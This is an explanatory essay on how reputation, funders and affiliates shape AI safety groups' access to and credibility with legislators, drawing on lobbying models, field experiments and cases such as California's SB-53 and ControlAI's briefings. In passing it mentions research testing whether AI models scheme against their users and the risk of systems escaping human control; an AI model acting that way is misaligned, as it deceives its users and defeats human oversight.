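# Why reputation matters for AI safety organisations that seek to persuade policymakers

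## What do AI safety groups need from policymakers?

AI safety organisations work to reduce the harm advanced artificial intelligence could do, especially extreme harms such as engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and systems that escape human control. Most are non-profits funded by donations. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field to two small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and its staff turned to the dangers in 2005. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The neighbouring AI ethics community shares some of the safety organisations' policy aims but concentrates on bias, transparency and power.

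The groups do different jobs. Apollo Research does technical work, testing whether AI models will scheme against their users. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a think tank that writes papers and hopes officials use them. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project press for particular laws in the United States, as ControlAI does in Britain. Some groups do more than one of these jobs, and the Center for AI Safety has a separate advocacy arm.

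AI safety groups need policymakers to different degrees. A researcher who finds a cheap way to make a model more reliable can hope that companies will adopt it without being required to, because they want reliable products. An adviser needs officials to read their advice. A group that presses for laws cannot succeed until legislators act, so it has the most to lose if they stop listening.

An AI safety group's theory of change is its account of the steps by which its work is meant to achieve its goal. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence (AI more capable than all of humanity together). The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process and persuade them to take a stance, which itself involves many smaller steps.

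### From a meeting to a law

Supporters of ControlAI describe its method as a funnel that runs from outreach to parliamentary action. The funnel has six steps if it is extended to the passage of a law, and different people can block each one.

1. An office grants a meeting. The person to win over is often a staffer, the employee who screens requests and advises on policy. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an account of briefing British legislators for ControlAI, recommends relentless polite follow-up, since a reply often depends on being at the top of the inbox on the right day.
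2. The listener understands the problem. García Martínez found 80 to 85 per cent of parliamentarians only somewhat familiar with AI. In Washington the listener may be a staffer alone. PauseAI's *US lobby guide* has volunteers explain the problem, tell a personal story, propose a remedy and then ask whether the member will co-sponsor a named bill. The staffer probably cannot answer on the spot, so the case has to survive a retelling to the boss.
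3. The legislator supports the idea in public. Now voters, colleagues and the party matter too, because the legislator must defend the position without the advocate in the room.
4. A member sponsors a bill or an amendment. This takes someone willing to spend time and favours on it and, in Congress, the leaders of the committee that handles the subject. A contributor to the discussion of *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* thought committees especially important for anyone with specific legislation to push.
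5. The text survives amendment. Companies, the executive and allied groups all want changes, and the sponsor has to decide which ones the bill can bear.
6. A majority votes for it and, in the American system, a president or governor signs it.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* describes how California passed an AI safety law on the second attempt. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB-1047, a bill that required safety tests before release and assigned liability for certain harms. Advocacy groups helped get it through the legislature despite fierce industry opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then appointed a panel, which suggested transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based a second bill, SB-53, on those suggestions. To help it pass, Wiener's team limited it to the largest companies and dropped compulsory outside audits.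 The governor's office brokered the final terms, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Much of the coalition behind SB-1047 had gone on to work on SB-53. If the advocacy groups had alienated their allies in 2024, they would have had to build a new coalition from scratch.

In March 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel used input from ControlAI to draft an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, described the episode in May, when the House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

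### Why offices depend on outsiders

García Martínez counted three to five staff in a typical MP's office, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the House of Lords often have less help, and some have no dedicated staff at all. In *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, a written answer to a fellow MP, Nichols (2026) says an MP's budget assumes a notional five full-time staff, though many members employ more. For 2026-27 that budget is £276,540, or £296,080 for a London seat, according to IPSA's *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets*. Evidence published by the UK Parliament mentions offices that employ ten or more people on the same budget, which implies many part-time contracts. Few of these staff can specialise in AI or any other subject.

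Congress has far more staff but also a much larger job, because its members write laws that civil servants would draft in a parliamentary system. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are about 40 per cent smaller than in 1980, and that the expert agencies serving Congress have shrunk by 45 per cent since the mid-1970s. Interns fill part of the gap. According to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, House offices had about two interns for every ten staff members in 2025, twice the 2020 ratio.

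Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice. The office produced some 750 reports before Newt Gingrich's Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. In its place, Congress has a team of more than 100 at the Government Accountability Office, fellowships that place technologists in members' offices, and many briefings from companies, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff, told Transformer that aides arrive with instructions to do something on AI but no further direction.

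Congressional staff report some recent improvement in access to expertise. Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis* reports that 6 per cent of senior staff surveyed by the Congressional Management Foundation in 2017 were very satisfied that members had the time and resources to understand policy. The foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* found that the share very satisfied with access to nonpartisan expertise rose by 20 points between 2022 and 2023, though staff still thought that Congress needed to improve.

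The director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that has since closed, estimated how much time a staffer has for one AI proposal. A staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy fields has 500 hours for technology. Divided among twenty topics, that leaves 25 hours for AI. If 25 AI proposals are in circulation, each gets one hour, or perhaps 20 or 30 minutes after interruptions. Every input is a guess by someone with a case to make for more lobbying, and a staffer whose boss cares about AI will spend far longer. But even with ten times as long, a staffer could not check a technical claim about AI from scratch, and so in practice has to choose whom to believe.

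### What companies can offer

AI companies compete with safety groups for policymakers' time, and they have more to offer. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Companies can hire former staffers, whose old colleagues take their calls, and current staffers know that a company may later hire them too. Companies can also promise to invest in a member's district, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology best, at salaries no legislature can match.

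Britain shows a similar imbalance in meetings with ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Both authors belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, but they worked from official disclosures that anyone can check. They concede that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and that ControlAI mostly seeks out backbenchers, so the two are not directly comparable.

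A small advocacy group has only information and whatever trust it can earn. García Martínez says that, at the start, an adviser from a civil society group lacks the authority to make the case for extinction risk on their own. The group therefore relied on other people's standing. It opened with a 2023 statement on that risk and let the parliamentarian read the list of signatories, which included Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies.

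Election money has complicated this contrast. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit whose network backed candidates favouring AI safety rules in the 2026 midterm elections. The safety side as a whole now has some money to offer or threaten with, but most groups that ask for meetings still have none, and the largest sum came from an AI company with its own interest in the rules.

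### Access, credibility and reputation

Tidewell, an invented group with four staff, writes to an MP because it wants AI companies to report serious accidents. It has *access* if the MP's researcher agrees to a meeting or just reads its two-page summary. Its *credibility* is the probability the researcher gives to its statements being true and competent. The researcher might give eight in ten to its summary of how airlines report accidents and four in ten to its forecast of AI in 2030.

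Tidewell's *reputation* is what a given audience believes about it from its past conduct and its ties. This researcher remembers that Tidewell's briefing last year proved accurate. Another researcher in the same building has heard only that Tidewell's founder used to work for a technology company, and thinks less of it, so Tidewell's reputation differs between the two. Tidewell can also have access without credibility. An old friend in the office may get it a meeting without making its forecast more believable.

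An *affiliate* is any person or body that outsiders link to an organisation, whether or not it welcomes the link. Tidewell's affiliates include its main donor, its founder, the groups that sign its open letters and the movement in which journalists place it. Suppose another group with the same donor gives the MP a false statistic, the MP repeats it in the Commons and has to apologise, and the researcher then cancels Tidewell's meeting. This is *reputational spillover*, a change in how people judge one organisation caused by what another did or is. Spillover can also help. If a respected engineers' institute had endorsed the donor's work, Tidewell might have got its meeting sooner.

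80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, warns would-be advocates that one badly run meeting might limit other groups' access or credibility, because legislators have so little time. It gives no example, so the warning is best read as a working belief among advocates.

### Shared funders and shared people

Spillover would matter less if the groups had little to do with one another. Many of them have a great deal in common.

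Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. A group of Oxford academics named it in 2011. Its followers first focused on causes such as global poverty and animal welfare, and many came to think that advanced AI was among the largest threats to humanity's future. The movement became an early source of money and recruits for AI safety.

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away most of their money through the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By October 2023, it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to Matsakis (2023) in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Its money reached the Center for AI Safety, the established think tank Center for a New American Security, and Rethink Priorities, which in turn funded the Institute for AI Policy and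 Strategy. It also pays for journalism about AI. Justen discloses in *A guide to the AI tribes* that it funds the Tarbell Center, Justen's employer.

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, saying they wanted to build advanced AI safely, and Moskovitz was an early investor. It supports some regulation of its own industry and backed that position with the $40 million gift. Outsiders can see it as an ally of the safety groups or as a firm those groups should be restraining.

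The overlap extends to people. Matsakis found that Daniel Colson, who founded the AI Policy Institute, had once co-directed a project to start EA student groups, and that Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation had co-founded Harvard's EA student group. Both leaders said their organisations were not then relying on Open Philanthropy's money. Gastfriend said he was funding his own, and Colson cited anonymous donors in technology and finance. An outsider who traced their biographies would still have placed both organisations in the same network as the groups Moskovitz funded, and opponents in Washington made such connections again in 2026.

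### The argument in four premises

Put together, these facts suggest an argument for treating reputation as part of the work:

1. The group's goal needs laws. A company that releases a risky system keeps the profit and spreads the danger over everyone else, so good advice alone will not restrain it.
2. Laws need access and belief. Legislators and their staff must hear the group out and think that what it tells them is probably true.
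3. Access and belief depend on reputation, because officials cannot check most claims for themselves.
4. Reputation depends partly on affiliates.

If all four hold, the actions of a funder or ally can change a group's chance of reaching its goal, even when the group itself has done nothing wrong.

Each premise is disputed. Some people who fear AI reject the first because they distrust the remedy. One critic replying to ControlAI's funding appeal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, argued that warnings about AI had already prompted Elon Musk and others to start OpenAI, and that frightened governments would also race to build ASI. The same critic wanted a mass movement able to overrule elites. This also challenges the second premise, because voters who threaten a legislator's seat do not need the legislator to believe them about neural networks. ControlAI's own plan relies on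 public pressure as well as briefings.

The third premise is weakest for offices that know least about the groups, since a legislator who has never heard of a group has no opinion of it. García Martínez also got more meetings from cold emails than expected. The word "partly" matters in the fourth premise because a busy staffer may never learn who funds a visitor, or may not care. ControlAI's appeal gives a reason to think some would care. In it, ControlAI warns that if everyone asking for a ban belongs to one small faction, officials will ignore that faction or even purge it.

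Small effects at separate steps compound. Suppose the AI safety group Tidewell writes to 100 offices, 50 agree to meet, and 30 per cent of those then support it, giving it 15 supporters. If a scandal at its donor cuts both rates by a fifth, 40 offices agree to meet and 24 per cent of those support it. That leaves between nine and ten supporters, a loss of 36 per cent. These numbers are invented, and if the scandal changed nobody's mind about Tidewell, the loss would be zero.

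## Why would a legislator's office trust an advocate, and does trust change what it does?

Staff in a legislator's office cannot check most of what advocates tell them, and they know every advocate wants something. Game theorists have worked out several reasons why staff might believe an advocate anyway. Some political scientists give belief a much smaller role in their explanations of lobbying. Others have run experiments on real officials and found different results for access, belief and votes.

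### What an unchecked message can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such a message when the listener knows that the speaker has different aims.

Suppose Tidewell, the invented group that wants AI companies to report serious accidents, knows how dangerous such accidents are on a scale from 0 to 100, while an MP knows only that every value is equally likely. The MP wants a rule as strict as the danger warrants, but Tidewell always wants it 10 points stricter. If the MP believed Tidewell's figure, Tidewell would gain by adding 10. Knowing this, the MP would subtract 10, Tidewell would add more, and precise figures would soon be meaningless.

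The MP can believe a vaguer message. If Tidewell says only whether the danger is above or below 30, the MP sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the danger is exactly 30, Tidewell would like a strictness of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two messages. At any lower danger it does better by saying "below", and at any higher danger by saying "above", so it has no reason to lie.

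If Tidewell wanted a rule only 5 points stricter than the MP did, it could credibly say whether the truth was below 13, between 13 and 47, or above 47. If it wanted a rule 25 or more points stricter, nothing it said would be believable. Under fairly general conditions, the speaker in this kind of model can reveal only which range the truth lies in. Crawford and Sobel also showed that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that messages take this form and confirmed the result.

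In the example, Tidewell's reassuring message narrows the danger to a band 30 points wide, while its alarming message narrows it only to a band of 70. Staff expect warnings from a group that wants strict rules, so they learn more when it concedes that some risk is small. An honest group can also lose credibility through no fault of its own. If the MP wrongly suspects Tidewell of wanting a rule 25 points too strict, perhaps because of who funds it, the MP will ignore even its true statements.

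### Credibility over repeated dealings

Tidewell hopes to meet the MP more than once, which gives it another reason to be honest. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only by conduct. A speaker becomes credible by being repeatedly accurate and useful. But a speaker with hostile motives also has reason to be accurate for a while, because a good record makes a later lie more effective. A good record is therefore evidence of good motives, but not proof, and the listener should be most careful when the stakes suddenly rise. For example, a staffer who had received ten accurate briefings on accident reporting would not be obliged to accept an eleventh on human extinction.

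Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the other side's motives is enough to preserve this incentive even when both sides know when their dealings will end. Without that doubt, nobody would have a reputation to protect in the last meeting, so nobody would have a reason to behave well in the one before it, and so on back to the first. But if the MP thinks that Tidewell might be the kind of group that never lies, Tidewell gains by acting like one, at least until the end is near.

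A simple inequality shows when honesty pays. Suppose Tidewell could gain *g* by misleading an office today. The office finds out with probability *q* and then refuses all further meetings, each worth *v* to Tidewell. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit of benefit at the next meeting. It is below 1 because Tidewell is impatient, or because it might not be around to collect. The lost meetings are worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays if

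*q* × *d* × *v* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *g* = 10, *v* = 4 and *d* = 0.8. All the future meetings together are then worth 16. If the office has a 70 per cent chance of discovering a lie, Tidewell loses 11.2 on average by lying, more than the 10 it gains. If the chance is 50 per cent, the average loss is only 8. Lying therefore benefits Tidewell only when the chance of discovery is below 62.5 per cent.

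An advocate who expects little time to remain has a lower *d*, so reputation restrains it less. This applies to a group whose only grant runs out in spring, and to an advocate who thinks superintelligence could soon make further lobbying pointless. Suppose the meetings are a year apart and the advocate sees a 30 per cent chance each year that it will be too late. Then *d* is at most 0.7 and the future meetings are worth about 9.3, so the advocate gains more from a lie worth 10 than it loses, even if the office is certain to find out. The same advocate probably also puts a high value on winning today, which raises *g*. A staffer who has heard the advocate's forecast could reasonably doubt that concern for its reputation will keep the advocate honest.

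The inequality leaves out conscience, and many people in the field would refuse to lie whatever they gained by it. It also counts meetings with only one office. Staff talk to each other, so one discovered lie could lose an advocate meetings with many offices within weeks, which matters even to an advocate in a hurry, who needs those meetings now.

The chance of discovery, *q*, depends on the claim. A researcher can check how much a company spent on lobbying in a few minutes, but nobody can check a forecast about AI in 2040 until 2040. Even then, a decade without disaster would not disprove a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of one. For the warnings AI safety groups care about most, *q* is close to zero, so the fear of being caught does little to keep anyone honest. Staff have to judge those warnings partly by how the group handles claims that staff can check.

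They also have some control over *q*. In *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993), politicians weigh the cost of gathering and digesting information against the benefit of re-election. They would like to save effort by relying on a lobbyist, but a lobbyist who knew they never checked would have no reason to tell the truth. Occasional checks can therefore make a whole series of briefings more believable. An advocate can make checking easier by giving page numbers and the names of people who disagree.

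The inequality includes only the liar's own losses. If an office that catches Tidewell lying also turns away other AI safety groups, those groups bear some of the losses. Tidewell then has less reason to be honest than the groups as a whole would want.

### Paying to be believed

Even a stranger can become more believable by spending money or effort to deliver a message. In a model Jan Potters and Frans van Winden published in 1992, an interest group knows whether the facts favour its policy, the policymaker does not, and the group has to pay to lobby. Suppose a reporting rule is worth 20 to Tidewell if AI accidents are common and 5 if they are rare, and lobbying for it costs 10. Tidewell will lobby only if accidents are common, so the MP can infer from the visit that they are. If lobbying cost 2, Tidewell would lobby either way, and the MP would learn nothing from the visit.

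Results are less clear-cut when the policymaker already leans towards the group's position. Potters and van Winden had concluded that, at intermediate costs, lobbying would then reveal either all of the truth or none of it. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, found another possible outcome, in which lobbying reveals part of the truth.

Effort is a sign of sincerity only if it is large for the person making it. A volunteer who takes two days off work to visit a legislator probably cares a great deal. Another visit from a company with permanent lobbyists nearby is much weaker evidence of this, even if the company spent more on it. However, a sincere volunteer can still make a great sacrifice for a mistaken belief.

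Professional lobbyists need politicians to believe what they say for their clients. *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers* (Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that politicians lack time more than expertise. In its model, a client wants a favour that the politician would refuse without further information. The politician can spend time investigating the request or rely on a lobbyist who knows its merits. If the lobbyist accepts every client, the politician learns nothing from the lobbyist's support, so clients have no reason to pay for it. A lobbyist who turns away weak requests earns the politician's trust, but clients with weak requests will then offer more money for the lobbyist's support. A lobbyist who shares the politician's aims finds it easier to refuse these clients and can earn more as a result.

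To test the idea, the researchers used reports that lobbyists for foreign governments must file under American law. They collected about 13,000 contacts with Congress between 2007 and 2010. Lobbyists were more likely to have contact with legislators whose politics resembled their own. About 2.3 per cent of possible pairs of lobbyist and legislator had contact, and a typical increase in political distance was associated with a fall of 1.65 percentage points in the chance of contact. Among pairs in contact, politically closer lobbyists brought fewer clients. Lobbyists also tended to receive higher fees when they had contact with like-minded legislators, especially if the client was an autocracy, whose requests a legislator might view with particular suspicion.

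These findings fit the idea that lobbyists earn trust by being selective, but the evidence is correlational. Hirsch and colleagues had to assume that lobbyists were usually more lenient towards clients than politicians were. The pattern also reversed among the most distant tenth of pairs, nearly all of them from opposite parties.

An AI safety group has no paying clients, but its allies would like it to repeat their statistics and sign their letters. If it sometimes declines, a legislator's office can learn more from the times it agrees.

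### Helping legislators who already agree

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that most lobbying has little to do with changing minds. They noted that studies had repeatedly found lobbyists spending most of their time with legislators who already agreed with them, whereas lobbyists trying to persuade or buy votes should concentrate on undecided legislators. Congressional offices also regularly sought out think tanks and public interest groups that had no campaign money to give and few members to mobilise.

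Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators have many goals and too little time to pursue them all. A member who wants cleaner air, cheaper medicines and a new bridge has to choose which to work on. Lobbyists specialise in one subject, so they can supply research, draft speeches, count likely votes and warn of an opponent's next move. In effect, they act as extra staff for legislators who share their goal.

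The effect depends on the kind of help a group gives. If it writes a speech that a member had already decided to give, the member saves several hours and may spend most of them on another project, such as a bridge. If it offers a good idea for an amendment, the member has to assign an assistant to develop it and then win over colleagues. Hall and Deardorff compare this second kind of help to a matching grant, because the member has to contribute effort to benefit from the group's. The office then gives more attention to the group's issue and has to put off some other project.

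In this account, deceit is largely not a problem, because a lobbyist who wants the same thing as the legislator has every reason to give the best advice available. This is consistent with the cheap-talk model, in which a speaker who shares the listener's aims can tell the whole truth and be believed.

The office still needs to trust that the group shares its goal and is competent. Hall and Deardorff think the first is rarely difficult to establish, because most groups take public positions. Competence matters because the member will read the group's figures aloud as their own. Hall and Deardorff warn that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill, and that even milder deceit can make a lobbyist lose access. They also cite research by Jeffrey Berry in which public interest groups attributed their advantage with legislators mainly to a reputation for accuracy and credibility.

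They argue that lobbyists should still try direct persuasion when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. They think these three conditions seldom hold together, because most legislators' positions are hard to change and much of the important work happens in committee or behind the scenes.

More recently, Serlin's *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) supported the general picture. Using data on district opinion and campaign contributions, it found that conservative groups were more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts. Lobbying had a modest estimated effect on votes, and on average it moved legislators towards what their districts wanted.

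The theory fits AI awkwardly because many legislators do not yet have a firm view on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) reports that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan before the parties began to divide. While legislators are undecided, a group has few allies to help and more minds it could change. As they take sides, groups that already have allies gain the advantage.

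The two accounts can also describe different stages of the same relationship. When a Labour MP used ControlAI's input to draft the shutdown amendment of March 2026, the group was subsidising an ally. If a briefing had made the MP an ally, persuasion came first.

### Who gets the meeting

In the summer of 2013, Kalla and Broockman ran the field experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. CREDO emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives to request meetings. All the members were from one party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill. In every district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend. The emails called these attendees "local campaign donors" in a randomly chosen third of cases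 and "local constituents" in the rest, and were otherwise the same.

Offices that knew of the donations were no more likely to offer a meeting. About 52 per cent did, compared with 57 per cent of the others. But the donors met more senior people. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 12.5 per cent of the donor cases and 2.4 per cent of the constituent cases. For any senior official, including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 per cent.

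These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain because the 12.5 per cent represents eight offices and the 2.4 per cent represents three. The emails did not say that anyone had donated to the member being contacted, so a personal donation might have had a larger effect. An office may have read the mention of donors as a sign that CREDO cared more about the bill.

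The experiment is discouraging for a group without donors because a few words about who was asking changed who came to the meeting. It is also encouraging because about half of the offices offered some kind of meeting after no more than two emails. But the experiment tested the effect of money, so it gives no direct evidence about trust.

In *More than Mere Access*, a survey experiment, 436 congressional staffers read about an imaginary request and reported what they would do. It found donors and lobbyists no more likely than constituents to get access. Kalla and Broockman also found no advantage for donors in getting a meeting at all, so the two studies conflict less than they may seem to. Staffers may also be reluctant to admit that money affects their decisions, even in an anonymous survey.

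Local government provides another negative result. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five American states and found no evidence that donors had better access. But officials have legal duties when handling such requests, and far more discretion over whom to meet.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimated the market value of connections from the earnings of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 per cent on average. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been more senior. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying for something besides expertise. A passage quoted in Marginal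 Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) reports that revenue also fell after a small group of unexpected departures. This matters because senators do not leave at random, and a senator who was losing influence might have had a lobbyist whose business was already shrinking.

The clients may have been paying for a friendship that led the senator to take the lobbyist's calls. Or the senator may have learned over years of working together that the lobbyist was reliable, in which case the 24 per cent is partly a price for trust. Hirsch and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, but revenue figures alone cannot show which is right, or whether the clients got the laws they wanted.

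A well-connected lobbyist can reach a committee chair, but a new group may have to start with whoever replies. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, argue that access to a legislator with little formal power can still be valuable if that legislator can sway someone who can block a proposal. In their theory, legislators pass information to each other, so a backbencher whom colleagues trust on technology could be more useful to Tidewell than a sceptical chair.

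The contents of a first email can also attract attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff tested this by emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy, in partnership with a leading AI think tank. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the emails contained either a story, expert information or background on the organisation. The researchers also compared economic arguments with ethical ones.

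*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, LSE, 2024) reports an experiment in which stories engaged legislators as well as expert information did, and ethical arguments did as well as economic ones in both parties. This is unusually direct evidence for AI groups, because the researchers measured how real legislative offices responded to emails about AI. But engaging with an email takes an office far less time than a meeting, and legislators' interest in AI has grown a great deal since 2021. Every email also came from the same partnership, so the experiment tested what a group should say but not whether a different group would have done better with the same words.

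### Whom officials believe

Carey Doberstein, a political scientist in Canada, tested whether officials judge the same research differently depending on who appears to have written it. Staff of British Columbia's public service read policy studies and rated their credibility. For half of the readers, Doberstein switched the names of the organisations behind the studies but left the contents unchanged. UBC Okanagan's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) reports that many gave a study more credibility if it seemed to come from a university rather than a think tank or advocacy group. Doberstein concluded in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that many officials seemed to consider most think-tank research not credible.

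The texts were the same, so differences in quality cannot explain the result. But the readers were career civil servants, who have more time for reports than elected members and less reason to care whether an author shares their politics. They were also rating studies for a researcher and had no decision to make.

In *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz tested whether low trust makes a source less persuasive. Cruz surveyed about 300 Chilean politicians, from local councillors to members of Congress, in spring 2022. The survey first asked how credible a politician like themselves would find various sources, an indirect wording meant to encourage honest answers. On a seven-point scale, interest groups averaged 4.3, while the combined average for an academic and a government agency was 5.5.

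Politics explained some of the distrust. Left-wing politicians gave a bank workers' union 4.9, while right-wing politicians gave it 3.9. The left gave the bankers' association 3.45, and the right gave it 4.2. But even politicians who shared a group's general outlook trusted it less than they trusted academics and agencies. Cruz also included an invented association for affordable housing, which scored 5.0, compared with 4.4 for the established environmental group Oceana. A new AI safety group may therefore begin with more goodwill than a well-known one that has made enemies, though the housing group's unusually appealing name may have raised its score.

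The politicians then read short descriptions of invented policies. Everyone saw the same text for a given policy, but Cruz varied the source named beside it. The politicians were no less persuaded when the source was an interest group, even though they had just rated such groups as less credible.

This survey is the most direct challenge to the idea that a group must be trusted to have influence. If politicians respond to a good argument whoever makes it, a damaged reputation should do a group little harm once it has their attention. But only about 13 per cent of the politicians contacted gave usable answers, and a sample of 300 could easily be too small to detect a modest difference. Politicians also risk nothing by supporting an imaginary policy in a survey. The source would matter more if they were repeating a group's claim in a debate, where opponents would look for errors.

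The American staffers in *More than Mere Access* were more likely to use information, and to recommend acting on it, if it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. We would expect this from the cheap-talk model and from Hall and Deardorff's theory, since in both, legislators have a reason to prefer like-minded advisers. A think tank's reputation can therefore help it with one party and hurt it with the other.

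Officials sometimes rely on cues that have little to do with accuracy. Hawkins, in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, reports an experiment that offered more than 2,000 Peruvian officials a website summarising research on development. They showed much more interest when the invitation came from American students than from Peruvian ones. The messenger's gender made no difference, and neither did telling them that other officials were interested. If that last result held elsewhere, advocates would gain little by telling one office how many others they had briefed. But Peruvian officials deciding whether to use a website are in a very different position from legislators who watch their colleagues before taking a political risk.

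All of these researchers varied the kind of messenger officials heard from. None tested whether officials believe a group with a record of accurate briefings less after it makes a public mistake. Their results therefore show that the source of a claim can affect whether officials believe it, but only indirectly support the idea that a group can earn or lose credibility through its conduct.

### What legislators do

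Measuring belief is easier than measuring its effect on legislation. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tried to measure that effect in two American state legislatures. Working lobbyists let the researchers choose at random which legislators would receive information about real bills, and the researchers then recorded which legislators publicly supported the bills. In the first experiment, they also had an employee of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus give the same information to a different set of legislators.

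| Year and state | Messenger | How legislators got the information | Sign of support | Effect in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, South | Disabled veteran and citizen advocate | In person | Co-sponsoring a bill | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 2016, South | Legislative staffer | In person | Co-sponsoring a bill | +4.0 (3.1) |
| 2016, North | Private college's lobbyist | Email | Tweet | −1.4 (1.4) |
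| 2017, North | Same lobbyist | Email and post | Tweet | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 2018, North | President of a colleges' association | Email | Tweet | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The comparison between the advocate and the staffer is the most relevant to trust, because both met legislators face to face and gave them the same facts. The advocate was a familiar figure, having interned in the legislature and continued to attend the caucus's meetings. Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staffers may be more credible.

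The numbers are too noisy to establish that. Legislators co-sponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills that the staffer explained to them and 16.3 per cent of those nobody had explained. But the staffer had by chance received more of the popular bills, and adjusting for this cut the difference from about ten points to four. The standard error, which measures how far chance could easily move an estimate, was 3.1 points. The staffer's true effect could therefore have been zero, and the advocate's could have been a gain of two or three points. An earlier experiment with the same staffer makes a real effect more plausible, since legislators who received information in that experiment were about 60 per cent more likely to support a bill.

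The northern experiments have a different weakness. Hardly any legislators tweeted about the programmes, regardless of what they were sent, and none did in 2018. A legislator could also have found an email convincing without thinking to tweet about it.

Camp and colleagues point out that they worked with bills whose contents were largely settled. A lobbyist may have more influence earlier, when a member is choosing which problem to work on or how to word a clause. Hall and Deardorff would expect the same, and would expect little effect from information sent to a whole legislature, since most members have no interest in the subject. Butler and Miller (2022) observe in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few researchers have traced lobbying to a bill's fate, partly because few legislatures record which groups took a position on which bill.

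Kalla and Broockman had a similar difficulty, because only nine of their 191 legislators co-sponsored the chemical bill during the study. The proportion who did so was the same whether or not the office had heard about donors. Several of the nine had never replied to the meeting request. Better access produced no visible gain in support, but with so few co-sponsors, the researchers could have detected only a very large effect.

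Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues review suggest that the person and the setting can matter more than the facts. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. The dinner may have created trust, or it may only have created a sense of obligation and given the lobbyist uninterrupted time.

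The largest effects on votes come from messages from the public. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, discusses two randomised experiments in which more than a tenth of the state representatives contacted changed their votes. In Michigan it took 22 phone calls, and in New Hampshire three emails. According to the post, the same number of messages would probably have less effect on members of Congress, who represent many more people and get more mail.

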